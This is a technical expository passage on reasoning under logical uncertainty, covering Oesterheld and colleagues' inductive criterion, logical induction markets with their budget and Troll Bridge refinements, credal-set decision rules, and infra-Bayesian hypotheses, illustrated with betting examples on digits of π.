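Promises are needed because a hypothesis judged only by its average reward may look bad after an unlucky choice of tests. Suppose the agent sometimes chooses between payments of 0.2 and 0.4, and sometimes between 0.6 and 0.9. One policy always takes the larger payment. Another takes the smallest payment above 0.5 if there is one, and otherwise the larger payment. If the agent tests the first policy only on the low pairs and the second only on the high pairs, their average rewards are 0.4 and 0.6, so the worse policy looks better. With promises, the first policy can promise 0.9 on every high pair, and no test will show this promise to be false. An agent that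 satisfies coverage therefore cannot keep estimating 0.6 on those pairs.

Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent by holding an auction among the hypotheses in every round. Each hypothesis bids its promise, or its whole wealth if that is less. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses that bid as its estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward, so hypotheses that promise too much lose wealth. Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance that adds up without limit over time, so one that starts badly is eventually tried again. The total allowance per round, averaged over time, shrinks to zero.

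### A digit of π or a certain sum

The main example is a repeated version of the choice between the π ticket and 0.6. In round t, the agent can take either a ticket that pays the 2ᵗ-th binary digit of π or a guaranteed sum x, which may change from round to round. Oesterheld and colleagues assume that the agent cannot predict these digits better than chance. The table shows how three hypotheses perform under that assumption.

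| Recommendation | Promise | Average change in record per test |
|---|---|---|
| Take the certain sum | x | 0 |
| Take the ticket | 0.49 | +0.01 |
| Take the ticket | 0.9 | −0.4 |

No overestimation alone requires very little here, since an agent could satisfy it by always taking the ticket and alternating between estimates of 0 and 1. But the hypothesis that promises x always delivers exactly x, so its record stays at 0 and the agent can reject it only finitely often. From some round onwards, the agent's estimate must be at least x, and so its average reward must be at least the average of x. An agent that always takes the certain sum, as a worst-case reasoner would, still satisfies this condition.

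The hypothesis that promises 0.49 rules that agent out if x is often lower. The hypothesis's record rises by 0.01 per test on average, so it does not fall to minus infinity, and the agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely often. The same holds for promises of 0.499, 0.4999 and so on. In the limit, the agent's estimate must therefore be at least the larger of 0.5 and x. The agent must also earn that much on average. If it can't predict the digits, it can do so only by taking the ticket when x is below 0.5 and the certain sum when x is above 0.5, except in a vanishing share of rounds.

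Suppose the values of x are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A reasoner who follows the worst-case rule always takes the certain sum and earns 0.5 per round on average. The agent in the limit earns 0.625, and someone who knew every digit would earn 0.75. So learning to use expected value provides half of the extra 0.25 that knowing the digits would provide, without computing any digit in advance.

### What the agent earns in the long run

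The first of the two main theorems covers guaranteed payoffs. Suppose that in every round the agent can efficiently identify an option that is certain to pay at least l, where l may vary between rounds and is efficient to compute. Then, in the limit, the agent's average reward is at least the average of l. The proof uses a hypothesis that recommends this option and promises l. The hypothesis's record never falls below 0, so the agent can reject it only finitely often. After the last rejection, the agent's estimates are at least l, and because the agent does not overestimate, its average reward must be at least the average of l in the limit.

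If l is the highest worst-case value available in each round, the theorem implies that in the long run the agent earns at least what a maximin reasoner is guaranteed. It may earn less than that in particular rounds, even infinitely many. The theorem also implies that the agent won't lose money on average to a bookie when it could have walked away with a guaranteed sum, but it does not rule out a Dutch book in the early rounds.

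The second theorem concerns options whose payoffs are pseudorandom: fixed, but unpredictable for a reasoner with limited computing power. Payoffs are pseudorandom with mean μ if no efficient method of selecting infinitely many rounds in advance finds payoffs whose average differs from μ. If one option in every round has pseudorandom payoffs with mean μ, and μ can be computed efficiently, then the agent earns at least μ on average in the limit. As with l, μ may change from round to round.

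The proof uses a hypothesis that recommends the option and promises slightly less than μ, say μ − 0.01. If the agent rejects this hypothesis infinitely often, it must also test it infinitely often. The agent's choice of when to test is an efficient method of selecting rounds, so the average payoff in the tests is μ and the record grows by 0.01 per test on average, which contradicts coverage. The digits must therefore be unpredictable to the agent, including the part of it that schedules the tests, as well as to the hypotheses. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the same result holds with probability 1 for truly random payoffs drawn independently.

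Both theorems give minimums. If some efficient hypothesis could predict the digits of π, the agent would learn to follow it and earn more than 0.5 from the tickets. Where payoffs are unpredictable, the agent comes to maximise expected value because that earns the most, not because it is built to. Its estimates for different bets need not be coherent in the way probabilities are, and Oesterheld and colleagues left open whether a stronger criterion could make them so.

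### The first bet

Neither theorem constrains any single bet, including the first. An agent could refuse the ticket at every price for the first million rounds and still satisfy the criterion, as long as the later decisions and rewards were unaffected. Those rounds don't change an average in the limit, and they change any record by only a finite amount. Oesterheld and colleagues say that a rational agent must converge to even odds on remote binary digits but need not start with them.

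They argue that no theory can do much better. They say no theory can give the best use of ten hours on a particular computer, or the odds to offer a colleague on an open conjecture. MacFie's point about single sentences helps to explain why. For any particular question, a program that prints the correct answer is the best one, and the only way to identify it is to know the answer. Over an infinite sequence of questions, a limited program may have no way to store or compute all the answers, so it makes sense to ask which limited program does best.

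The agent's learning speed depends on details that the criterion leaves open. In the auction, one allowed scheme gives the i-th hypothesis an allowance of 1/(n × i²) in round n. The agent's total overestimation cannot exceed the total allowance, which is about 24 after a million rounds, or an average of 0.000024 per round. But if the tenth hypothesis has won nothing, it needs more than 10¹⁷ rounds to accumulate 0.4. If it is the only hypothesis that recommends the ticket, the agent could keep accepting a certain 0.4 instead for all that time.

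Replacing n with √n in the formula cuts this wait to about 430 rounds, but it raises the limit on overestimation after a million rounds to about 0.003 per round. Both schemes satisfy the theorems, so a reasoner with a few hundred bets ahead of it cannot determine from the theorems alone whether to behave like an expected-value reasoner.

### Probabilities learned from frequencies

These results answer part of the objection that an expected-value reasoner's probabilities are arbitrary. Coherence allows a probability of 0.9 for each digit of π being odd, but experience counts against it. Of the first 1,000 digits after the decimal point, 516 are odd. A reasoner who gave each of them a probability of 0.9, and paid 85 cents per digit for a ticket worth $1 if that digit was odd, would have spent $850 and collected $516. Under the inductive criterion, a hypothesis that promises such returns soon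 builds up a record that justifies rejecting it, whatever the agent believed at first. Logical inductors also learn the frequencies of pseudorandom sequences.

The worst-case rule cannot learn from frequencies, because evidence short of proof leaves its values unchanged.

An agent can learn from frequencies only if somebody settles the bets. In the example with the 2ᵗ-th digits, the bet in round 50 is on a digit beyond the 10¹⁵-th, and the bet in round 333 is on one beyond the 10¹⁰⁰-th. The theory assumes that the agent sees its reward in every round, but at some point nobody will be able to compute the digit and pay. The agent can then only extrapolate from the digits already computed. This is reasonable if later digits behave like earlier ones, which the theorem about pseudorandom payoffs assumes but does not prove.

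The reasoner must also decide which frequency applies. About 1 in 230 numbers below 10¹⁰⁰ is prime, but among those ending in 7 it is about 1 in 92. With enough bets, the settled bets can determine the choice, because a hypothesis that uses the last digit can correctly predict higher payoffs on numbers ending in 7. With few bets, the choice is a matter of judgement, and MacFie lists how a question is assigned to a class among the sources of subjectivity in such probabilities.

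This is most serious for a statement that belongs to no obvious sequence. MacFie discusses an example from the logician Kurt Gödel, the claim that for every n there is a digit other than 0 between the n-th and the n²-th decimal digits of π. Gödel thought its probability approaches 1 as people verify it for larger n. The logician George Boolos asked how anyone would calculate this probability, and for which n it would pass 0.999. Counting successful cases does not answer his question, because a bet on the claim covers all the cases together and pays only once.

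A bet on P = NP has the same difficulty. One reasoner might compare it with other conjectures about efficient algorithms, and another with all famous open problems. They could price the bet quite differently, and neither would have a long enough record of similar settled bets to show that the other was wrong.

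## Logical induction, which uses both valuations

A reasoner could also let many trading strategies bet on all sentences at once and use the resulting prices as probabilities. This would give a probability for every sentence, even one like P = NP that belongs to no obvious sequence. Garrabrant and colleagues call this method logical induction. They measure a trader's losses in the worst plausible world, yet the prices come to behave like probabilities and expected values.

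### Prices, theorems and traders

Each day the reasoner names a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence, and must buy or sell shares at that price. A price of 0.75 means the reasoner gives the sentence a probability of 75%. Meanwhile, a theorem prover keeps adding sentences to D.

A trader is a sequence of strategies, one for each day. The strategy for day n is a rule that takes all prices through day n and returns an order to buy or sell shares. An efficient trader must write down this rule in time polynomial in n.

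Traders buy and sell at the day's prices, so every trade is worth zero at those prices. If φ costs 40 cents and ψ costs 30 cents, then buying 3 shares of φ and selling 2 of ψ costs 60 cents, and the trade is the bet −0.6 + 3φ − 2ψ. The trader gains only if the sentences turn out to be worth something other than their prices.

Strategies must also be continuous, meaning that a small change in prices changes the order only slightly. Without this condition there might be no stable prices, because prices and trades depend on each other. For example, a sentence might be true exactly when its own price on day n is below 50 cents. A trader that buys it below 50 cents and sells it otherwise would trade at every price. A continuous trader that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between.

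### When a trader exploits the prices

Let Hₙ be a trader's total holdings after day n, including cash, written as a single bet, and let W(Hₙ) be the value of that bet in a world W. The trader exploits the prices if the set of values W(Hₙ), over every day n and every world W that is plausible on that day, has a lower bound but no upper bound. The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader exploits the prices, and a computable sequence of prices that meets it is a logical inductor.

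Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents and a trader buys one share a day. If the sentence enters D on day 100, the trader's net worth is lowest on day 99, when it has spent $49.50 and its shares are still worthless in some plausible worlds. From day 100 onwards, every plausible world values each share at $1, so the trader's net worth is 50 cents times the number of days. The trader exploits the prices because its net worth never falls below −$49.50 and grows without limit.

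The definition measures a trader's risk by its value in the worst plausible world, but counts a gain that occurs in even one plausible world. Suppose the price of φ keeps falling, and a trader buys one share at 50 cents, another at 25 cents, another at 12.5 cents and so on. It spends less than $1 in total, and after 20 purchases its net value is more than $19 in any plausible world where φ is true. If the price falls towards zero and no proof ever refutes φ, as when φ is an independent sentence, this trader exploits the prices without ever collecting a payment.

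The strict treatment of losses disqualifies some traders that look successful. Suppose the price of an unresolved sentence swings between 40 and 60 cents forever. A trader buys 10 shares at the low price and sells them at the high one, then does the same with 100 shares, then 1,000. It makes $2, $20 and $200 on these batches. But while it holds the third batch, it has spent $400 on it and earned only $22 from the first two, so it is worth −$378 in a plausible world where the sentence is false. Its worst-case value falls much further with each later batch, without limit. A trader that buys and sells a single share each time never falls below −40 cents and gains 20 cents per swing, so it does exploit the prices. Garrabrant and colleagues use essentially this argument to prove that the price of every sentence in a logical inductor converges to a limit.

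A market that priced each unresolved sentence at its worst-case value of zero would not be a logical inductor. Each day a trader could choose a new remote digit of π and get one free share each of "this digit is 7" and its negation. The pair is worth $1 in every plausible world, so the trader's guaranteed net worth would rise by $1 a day. A worst-case reasoner avoids this loss by setting separate buying and selling prices, which a logical inductor cannot do.

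### How the algorithm sets prices

Garrabrant and colleagues construct a logical inductor by giving every trader a budget, combining the traders into a pool, and choosing prices at which the pool cannot make a significant profit.

The algorithm uses worst-case valuation to enforce each trader's budget. Suppose a trader has a budget of b dollars. If its own trades were worth −b or less in some plausible world on any earlier day, the algorithm cancels all its later trades. Otherwise, the algorithm checks whether today's trade would lose more in any plausible world than the trader has left there, which is b plus the worth of its earlier trades in that world. If so, the algorithm shrinks the whole trade until the trader can afford it in every plausible world.

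For example, suppose a trader with a budget of $10 holds the bet −5 + 10φ + 10ψ and now wants to buy 40 shares of φ at 25 cents each. The purchase loses $10 if φ is false. If ψ is false too, the existing bet leaves the trader only $5 to cover that loss, so the algorithm halves the order to 20 shares. But if "φ or ψ" is in D, no plausible world makes both sentences false, so the trader has $15 to cover the loss wherever φ is false, and the algorithm allows the whole order.

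The pool must include every efficient trader. A program can list them all by pairing every computer program with every polynomial and cutting off each program when it exceeds the time limit given by its polynomial. The k-th trader joins on day k. Nobody knows in advance how much a trader needs to risk, so the pool contains a copy of each trader for every whole-dollar budget. The trades of the copy of trader k with budget b are multiplied by 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. With these weights, the whole pool can lose at most $2.

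If an efficient trader could exploit the prices, its losses would have a limit, so one of its copies would have a large enough budget never to be restricted. That copy makes up a tiny but fixed fraction of the pool. Its gains would have no upper limit, even after multiplying them by that fraction and subtracting the $2 that the others might lose. The pool would therefore exploit the prices too, so the algorithm needs to defeat only the pool.

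The algorithm looks for prices at which the pool of traders cannot profit. Suppose we raise the price of each sentence by the number of shares the pool would buy and lower it by the number it would sell, while keeping it between 0 and 1. Because the strategies are continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the pool buys only sentences that cost $1 and sells only sentences that cost nothing, so it cannot profit in any world. *Existence Proof of Logical Inductor* (Fletcher, 2017) calls them the trader's "fair prices". The algorithm searches for a close enough approximation, at which the pool gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n in any world. These gains total less than $1 over all days, so neither the pool nor any trader in it exploits the prices.

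A simplified case shows why these prices resemble averages. Let p be the price of φ, and suppose that one group of traders wants to buy 6 × (0.7 − p) shares and another wants 4 × (0.2 − p), where a negative number means selling. Together they want 5 − 10p shares, which is zero at a price of 0.5, the average of 0.7 and 0.2 with weights 6 and 4. If the first group has lost money on other bets and its budgets limit its orders to a third of their size, the price falls to about 0.37.

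The price-setting step does not use D. Unless a trader runs its own theorem prover, theorems enter the algorithm only through the budgets, where they remove worlds from the worst-case calculation. Traders whose bets conflict with proofs lose money in every plausible world and eventually lose their influence, while those whose bets agree with proofs can afford larger trades. So the algorithm uses worst-case values to limit how much each trader can bet, and the prices that balance those bets serve as the reasoner's probabilities.

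### Coherence in the limit

P∞(φ) is the price that φ approaches as the days go on. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that these limiting prices are coherent, meaning that they form a probability distribution over the worlds consistent with the full axioms. Every provable sentence has a limiting price of 1, and every refutable sentence has a limiting price of 0. If the axioms prove that φ and ψ exclude each other, then P∞("φ or ψ") = P∞(φ) + P∞(ψ).

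*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes the proof as a translation of the usual Dutch book arguments into trades. Suppose the reasoner has proved that φ and ψ exclude each other, but its prices settle at 40 cents for φ, 30 cents for ψ and 60 cents for "φ or ψ". Each day a trader sells one share of φ and one of ψ for a total of 70 cents and buys one share of "φ or ψ" for 60. The payoffs of these shares cancel out in every plausible world, so the trader gains 10 cents a day and its total profit grows without limit.

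If "φ or ψ" instead costs more than the other two together, the trader makes the opposite trade. In logical induction this trade works even if nobody ever learns which sentence is true, because every share has a value in every plausible world. This is why the limiting prices add up exactly, unlike buying prices in Walley's theory.

The criterion also affects prices before the limit. Suppose a program can quickly write down an infinite list of sentence pairs φₙ and ψₙ, where "φₙ or ψₙ" is always provable but the proofs get longer and longer. On day n, the worst-case value of −5 + 10φₙ + 10ψₙ may still be −$5, because D does not yet contain the proof. But the bet is worth at least $5 in every world consistent with the full axioms. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that its value at day-n prices must therefore be at least $5 in the limit as n grows, so the day-n prices of φₙ and ψₙ must sum to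 at least 1 in the limit. Otherwise a trader could profit by repeatedly buying underpriced pairs and waiting for the proofs.

The general theorem covers any sequence of bets of limited size that a program can list efficiently. In the limit, the value of the n-th bet at day n's prices lies between its smallest and largest payoffs in the worlds consistent with the axioms. These worlds form a smaller set than the plausible worlds, so the worst and best cases can be closer together than any bounds the reasoner could calculate on day n.

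All these results concern the long run. If someone set all of a logical inductor's prices to zero on day 23, the altered sequence would still satisfy the criterion, because a trader can make only a limited profit from a finite number of bad days. So the criterion, like that of Oesterheld and colleagues, does not constrain any single bet. How long the prices take to become reasonable is part of the question of running time.

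### One in ten for a digit of π

A logical inductor can learn how often 7 appears among remote digits of π, even if it cannot compute those digits when it sets its prices. Let φₙ be the sentence "the Ack(n, n)-th decimal digit of π is 7". Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows so quickly that Ack(4, 4) is already far larger than 10¹⁰⁰. A program can easily write down these sentences, but settling each one takes an enormous computation.

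Garrabrant and colleagues call such a sequence pseudorandom with frequency p if the fraction of true sentences approaches p in every efficient selection. Oesterheld and colleagues use a similar condition for payoffs. Selections may also depend on the market's own prices and give sentences fractional weights. If the sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p, the price of φₙ on day n approaches p. For the digits of π, the price approaches 10 cents, assuming nobody can efficiently predict whether these digits are sevens.

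The proof shows how limiting worst-case losses can lead to a price that matches an average. Suppose the price of φₙ on day n keeps falling to 8 cents or below. A trader that buys at those prices gains at least 2 cents per share on average once the digits are known. But it cannot buy a share every time, because the proofs come later and later and its unsettled bets would pile up. In some plausible world, all of those bets lose. The trader therefore never holds more than one unsettled share in total, and waits for old bets to be settled before making new ones. Its unsettled bets can then cost it at most $1, while its total profit on settled bets grows without limit. The same argument, with selling instead of buying, rules out prices that keep rising to 12 cents.

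The frequency of true sentences need not converge. Garrabrant and colleagues consider a sequence of sentences in clusters of 1, 10, 100 and so on, where every sentence in the k-th cluster says that the Ack(k, k)-th digit of π is even. The tenth cluster has a billion sentences, which are either all true or all false. If the digit is unpredictable, 50 cents is the sensible price for each sentence, even though it will look badly wrong for most of the cluster whichever way the digit turns out. A stronger version of the theorem gives this price, because it uses the frequency only on selections spread out enough for earlier sentences to be settled before much weight falls on later ones.

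### The expected value of an unknown number

Bets can also depend on a number, such as the output of a long computation. Garrabrant and colleagues define a logically uncertain variable as a formula that the axioms prove to have exactly one value. For a variable X between 0 and 1, the expected value on day n is

Eₙ(X) = (1/n) × [Pₙ("X > 0") + Pₙ("X > 1/n") + … + Pₙ("X > (n − 1)/n")],

where Pₙ is the price on day n. The number of steps grows with n, so the estimate becomes finer each day.

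For instance, let X be one tenth of a remote decimal digit of π, and suppose the reasoner gives each possible digit a probability of 0.1. On day 10, the prices in the formula are 0.9 for "X > 0", 0.8 for "X > 0.1" and so on down to 0 for "X > 0.9". The expected value of X is the average of these ten prices, 0.45. A contract that pays 10 cents times the digit therefore has an expected value of 45 cents. Its worst-case value is zero, because the digit might be 0.

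The formula above always gives a result between 0 and 1, because it averages prices that are themselves between 0 and 1. A more familiar method, which divides the range from 0 to 1 into intervals, multiplies each interval's probability by its position, and adds the results, can give an expected value above 1. For example, a reasoner that has not yet noticed that X has only one value might be certain both that X lies just above 0.5 and that it lies just above 0.7, and the expected value would then be about 1.2.

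These expected values converge to the average of X over all worlds consistent with the axioms, weighted by the limiting prices. If the axioms prove that Z = aX + bY, the expected value of Z approaches a times that of X plus b times that of Y. This also holds for sequences of variables, with each one valued on its own day. So in the long run a package is worth the sum of its parts, as the expected-value school requires, although the reasoner may violate this rule on any given day. Similar theorems relate the reasoner's current expectations to its later ones.

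### No limit on bets that a proof has settled

The budgets limit only worst-case losses, so they don't limit how many shares of φ a trader can buy for less than $1 once φ is in D. φ is then true in every plausible world, so the purchase is profitable in all of them. A trader with a budget of $1 could spend $990,000 on a million shares at 99 cents each, for a profit of $10,000 in every plausible world.

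*Passing Troll Bridge*, a post on the forum LessWrong, identifies this loophole while discussing a decision problem about a bridge. *Troll Bridge* states the general rule that a troll blows up the bridge if an agent would cross it for a "dumb reason". In *Passing Troll Bridge*, the agent chooses the action with the higher expected value according to a logical inductor, but occasionally explores by acting at random. Crossing is worth 1 and staying behind is worth 0.5, but if the agent crosses while exploring, the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0.

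The agent ought to cross, but an argument based on Löb's theorem suggests that it will learn not to. The theorem states that if a theory proves "if X is provable, then X is true", then it also proves X. Let X be "if the agent crosses, the bridge blows up". If a proof of X appeared, a trader could bet an enormous amount on X at no risk, which would push the price of X almost to 1. The agent would then believe X and cross only when exploring, which is exactly when the troll blows up the bridge. So a proof of X would make X true, and by Löb's theorem X is provable.

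Adding an "enforcer", a trader with a large budget that bets on a safe crossing, would not prevent this. Because of the loophole, even the smallest opponent can outbid the enforcer once there is a proof. According to the post, the largest number of shares that a trader can name grows double-exponentially with the day. The enforcer is still restricted by its budget, because it loses money in every plausible world when it bets against the proved sentence.

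### A budget counted in shares

The post fixes this by replacing the loss in each plausible world with the total number of shares in the trade. A share can never gain or lose more than $1, so the trade can't lose more than that number of dollars in any world, plausible or not. If the number of shares exceeds the money the trader has left in some plausible world, the algorithm shrinks the trade until it no longer does. The trader must also stop trading permanently if its worth reaches −b.

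The earlier trader with a $10 budget and holdings of −5 + 10φ + 10ψ shows the difference. The table gives the most shares of φ it can buy at 25 cents each.

| What the reasoner has proved | Original budget | Modified budget |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about φ or ψ | 20 | 5 |
| "φ or ψ" | 60 | 15 |
| φ | No limit | 15 |

Under the modified budget, a proof of φ lets the trader buy no more than a proof of "φ or ψ" does, because in both cases the trader has at least $15 left in every plausible world.

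A proof can therefore no longer force the price to $1 immediately. Suppose that n days after the proof of φ, its price is still 1/n² dollars below $1. An efficient trader that buys n³ shares that day makes n dollars in every plausible world. It can repeat this every day with larger orders and no risk, so it exploits the prices, and they do not satisfy the logical induction criterion. The modified algorithm's share limit keeps the trader from placing orders large enough to close the gap.

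The post argues that the modified prices keep all the properties proved by Garrabrant and colleagues. A trader still can't exploit these prices if its orders stay below its lowest plausible wealth plus some constant. Almost all the traders in the original proofs already meet this condition, because they have to avoid unlimited debt. The trader that bets on digits of π, for example, never holds more than one unsettled share. Most of the theorems depend on one lemma about traders that repeatedly earn at least a fixed rate of return, and those traders also meet the condition. In the remaining proofs, according to the post, the traders can be changed to trade at most one share a day and still exploit any prices that violate the theorem. The criterion is therefore plausibly stronger than its known consequences require, though the post sketches these changes without writing out each proof.

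The case that the agent will now cross the bridge is less complete. The enforcer buys bets on a safe crossing whenever they cost less than 51 cents, which keeps the expected value of crossing above 0.505, just enough to beat staying behind. Its opponents lose money on average, because they must sell it these bets for at most 51 cents and the bets nearly always pay $1. The share limit also prevents them from overwhelming it with one huge order. This suggests that an enforcer with enough money will almost certainly never go broke, but the inference relies on an unproved extension of the "gambler's ruin" results, which describe how players lose their money in unfavourable games. The argument also assumes that news of explosions does not arrive disproportionately early.

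The modified budget blocks the argument from Löb's theorem because the agent might not believe X even if a proof of X appeared. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* describes this kind of solution as "loose" in its observance of logic. Its goal is instead a solution in which the probability of a sentence goes to 1 as soon as a proof appears. The looseness can make prices too low to use for valuing bets. A share of a proved sentence has a worst-case value of $1, so a reasoner that sells it for less accepts a price below even the most cautious valuation.

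## Sets of probabilities and infra-Bayesianism

A credal set is a set of probability distributions that together represent an imprecise state of belief. A reasoner can build one by adding its own judgements to what it has proved. Logical induction uses worst-case and expected-value valuation at separate steps, but a credal set combines them in a single formula.

### Judgements as accepted bets

A judgement is a bet that the reasoner accepts even though it might lose. Suppose a reasoner thinks that the 10¹⁰⁰-th decimal digit of π is probably not 7, and agrees to pay 85 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it is not. A probability distribution over the plausible worlds agrees with this judgement if it gives the accepted bet an expected value of at least zero. Here that means giving "not 7" a probability of at least 0.85. The credal set C contains every distribution that agrees with all the accepted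 bets. The lower expectation of a bet B is its smallest expected value over that set:

L(B) = the minimum, over all p in C, of the sum of p(W) × W(B).

The judgement raises the lower expectation of the ticket on "not 7" from zero to 85 cents and leaves that of the ticket on "7" at zero. It also reduces the largest expected value of the ticket on "7" from $1 to 15 cents. *Imprecise Probability I* treats the smallest and largest probabilities of an event as its buying and selling prices, so the reasoner would now sell that ticket for 15 cents.

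Each new judgement removes distributions from the set, so it can raise a bet's lower expectation but never reduce it. The table shows this for the earlier bet −5 + 10φ + 10ψ, before any proof of "φ or ψ".

| Purchases the reasoner accepts | Condition on the probabilities | Lower expectation |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | −$5 |
| φ at 20 cents | P(φ) is at least 0.2 | −$3 |
| φ at 20 cents and ψ at 30 cents | P(φ) is at least 0.2 and P(ψ) at least 0.3 | $0 |

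If the reasoner is also willing to sell at those prices, P(φ) must be exactly 0.2 and P(ψ) exactly 0.3. The expected value of the bet is then 0 under every distribution in the set. The set still contains many distributions, because the judgements don't determine how φ and ψ are related, so a ticket on "φ and ψ" could be worth anything from 0 to 20 cents.

If the reasoner makes no judgements, the credal set contains every distribution, so L(B) is the worst-case value. If the reasoner names one price for each bet, at which it would either buy or sell, at most one distribution remains and L(B) is the expected value. The earlier mixture of (1 − δ) times the expected value and δ times the worst-case value lies between these extremes. Its credal set contains every distribution of the form (1 − δ)p + δq, where p is the reasoner's own distribution and q can be any distribution. If p gives the π ticket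 a 0.5 probability of paying and δ = 0.2, that probability ranges from 0.4 to 0.6 across the credal set.

The lower expectation can also be found without probabilities. It is the highest price at which buying B is at least as good, in every plausible world, as some combination of bets the reasoner already accepts. In the second row of the table, a reasoner that receives $3 to take the bet ends up with −2 + 10φ + 10ψ. That total is never less than −2 + 10φ, the result of buying φ ten times at 20 cents. So a reasoner that accepts those purchases should also accept the bet with the $3.

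Halpern and Pucella, in *Characterizing and Reasoning about Probabilistic and Non-Probabilistic Expectation*, report that a valuation meets Walley's three conditions for coherent buying prices exactly when it is the lower expectation for some set of distributions. Each such valuation corresponds to exactly one closed, convex set of distributions. A convex set contains every weighted average of its members, and a closed set includes its boundary. A set that allows φ only the probabilities 0.3 and 0.7 is not convex, but it gives the same lower expectations as one that also allows every probability in between. Many writers therefore require credal sets to be closed and convex from the start.

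### Choosing with a credal set

Maximin picks the option with the highest lower expectation. Two other rules compare the options under each distribution separately:

- Maximality rejects an option if a single alternative has a higher expected value under every distribution in the set.
- E-admissibility, a rule of Isaac Levi's, allows an option only if it has the highest expected value under at least one distribution in the set.

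The three rules each give a different answer in Seidenfeld's earlier example, a choice between a certain 0.4, a ticket that pays 1 if φ is true, and a ticket that pays 1 if φ is false.

| Probability of φ | Maximin picks | Maximality allows | E-admissibility allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything from 0 to 1 | The certain 0.4 | All three options | Either ticket |
| 0.45 to 0.7 | The ticket on φ | Either ticket | Either ticket |
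| Exactly 0.7 | The ticket on φ | The ticket on φ | The ticket on φ |

In the first row, maximality permits the certain 0.4 because each ticket is worth less than 0.4 under some distribution. E-admissibility rules it out because under every distribution at least one ticket is worth 0.5 or more. When the set contains only one distribution, all three rules agree with the expected-value school.

With no judgements, maximality becomes strict dominance, which rejects an option only if some alternative pays more in every plausible world. The set of all distributions includes, for each plausible world, one that puts all its probability there, so an alternative that is better under every distribution must pay more in every world. Conversely, an alternative that pays more in every world has a higher average under any distribution. Ordinary dominance rejects more options because it requires the alternative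 to pay more in some worlds and no less in the others. For example, a free π ticket dominates having no ticket, but maximality allows the reasoner to turn it down because both pay nothing if the digit is 0.

Maximality and E-admissibility often permit several options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes this from indifference by the effect of a small improvement. If someone were indifferent between the tickets on φ and not-φ, adding a cent to one of them would make them prefer it. But if the probability of φ could be anything from 0 to 1, both tickets remain permissible after the cent is added, because each is still much better than the other under some distributions.

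Elga used his pair of bets, which together guarantee a gain of 5, to argue that no rule for credal sets could forbid refusing both. According to the encyclopedia, he withdrew this claim after other philosophers pointed to rules that forbid it. Maximality also forbids refusing both bets, as long as the reasoner compares whole plans instead of single offers.

E-admissibility depends on more than lower expectations. Suppose the certain payment is 0.6 instead of 0.4. If the probability of φ can be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, E-admissibility allows the payment because it is the best option at 0.5. If the only possible probabilities are 0.3 and 0.7, E-admissibility forbids the payment because one of the tickets has expected value 0.7 under each. The lower expectations are the same in both cases, so maximin takes the 0.6 either way.

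Credal sets can also justify patterns of choice that no single distribution can. In Daniel Ellsberg's example, an urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". The first preference requires red to be more probable than blue, and the second requires the opposite. If the credal set allows every possible split of the 60 marbles, the lower expectation of a $1 ticket is 1/3 for red, 0 for blue, 2/3 for "not red" and 1/3 for "not blue", so maximin agrees with both preferences.

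### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory developed by the mathematicians Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, uses credal sets to describe a reasoner that learns as it acts. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis gives a probability to every possible sequence of observations. But the world may be too complex for any hypothesis the reasoner can handle, especially if the world contains other reasoners. In infra-Bayesianism a hypothesis is a set of distributions, so it can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. The reasoner has Knightian uncertainty about the open part, meaning that it assigns that part no single probability.

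For example, a hypothesis could be the set of all distributions under which each even-numbered bit of an infinite sequence is 1 with probability 0.5, whatever the earlier bits were. This places no constraint on the odd-numbered bits. The table gives the range of expected values for four tickets that each pay $1.

| The ticket pays if | Smallest expected value | Largest expected value |
|---|---|---|
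| Bit 2 is 1 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Bit 1 is 1 | $0 | $1 |
| Bits 1 and 2 match | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Bits 2 and 3 match | $0 | $1 |

The third ticket has an exact value even though it depends on an unknown bit, because the coin flip for bit 2 is as likely to match bit 1 as not, whatever bit 1 is. The fourth ticket has no exact value, because whatever produces bit 3 may see bit 2 first and always choose the opposite.

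The reasoner takes the worst case only within each hypothesis. It weighs the hypotheses by ordinary probabilities, so a bet's value is the probability-weighted average of its lower expectations under the hypotheses. Suppose the coin-flip hypothesis has probability 0.6 and another hypothesis, under which each odd bit is 1 with probability at least 0.8, has probability 0.4. The ticket on bit 1 is then worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32.

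This weighing prevents an unlikely hypothesis from determining the choice by itself. Suppose the reasoner gives 5% probability to a hypothesis under which the seller might never pay anyone, and 95% to the coin-flip hypothesis. A ticket that pays $1 if bit 2 is 1 is then worth 47.5 cents, and one that pays 60 cents in the same case is worth 28.5 cents. The reasoner picks the $1 ticket, because both tickets are worth zero under the pessimistic hypothesis and it does not affect the comparison. If the reasoner instead combined the two hypotheses into a single credal set, both tickets would be worth zero and maximin could not choose between them.

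The weighted sum is still a lower expectation over a credal set. Each member of this set is an average of distributions, one from each hypothesis, weighted by the hypotheses' probabilities. The general theory extends credal sets slightly by adding an offset term to the probabilistic part of each member, as *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) explains. The offset matters for updating because it records what the reasoner would have earned if it had observed something else.

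### Learning part of a pattern

*Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) showed that for any countable list of hypotheses of this kind, some forecaster's predictions converge, with probability 1, to every hypothesis on the list that the true distribution satisfies. In one example, the bits come in pairs and the second bit of each pair repeats the first. The forecaster learns to expect the repetition even if an adversary chooses the first bits after seeing its forecasts.

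The proof adapts the market from logical induction, with gamblers in place of traders. Each hypothesis has gamblers who make money if the hypothesis is true and the forecast departs from it. Since no gambler can win an unlimited amount, the forecast can't keep departing from a true hypothesis.

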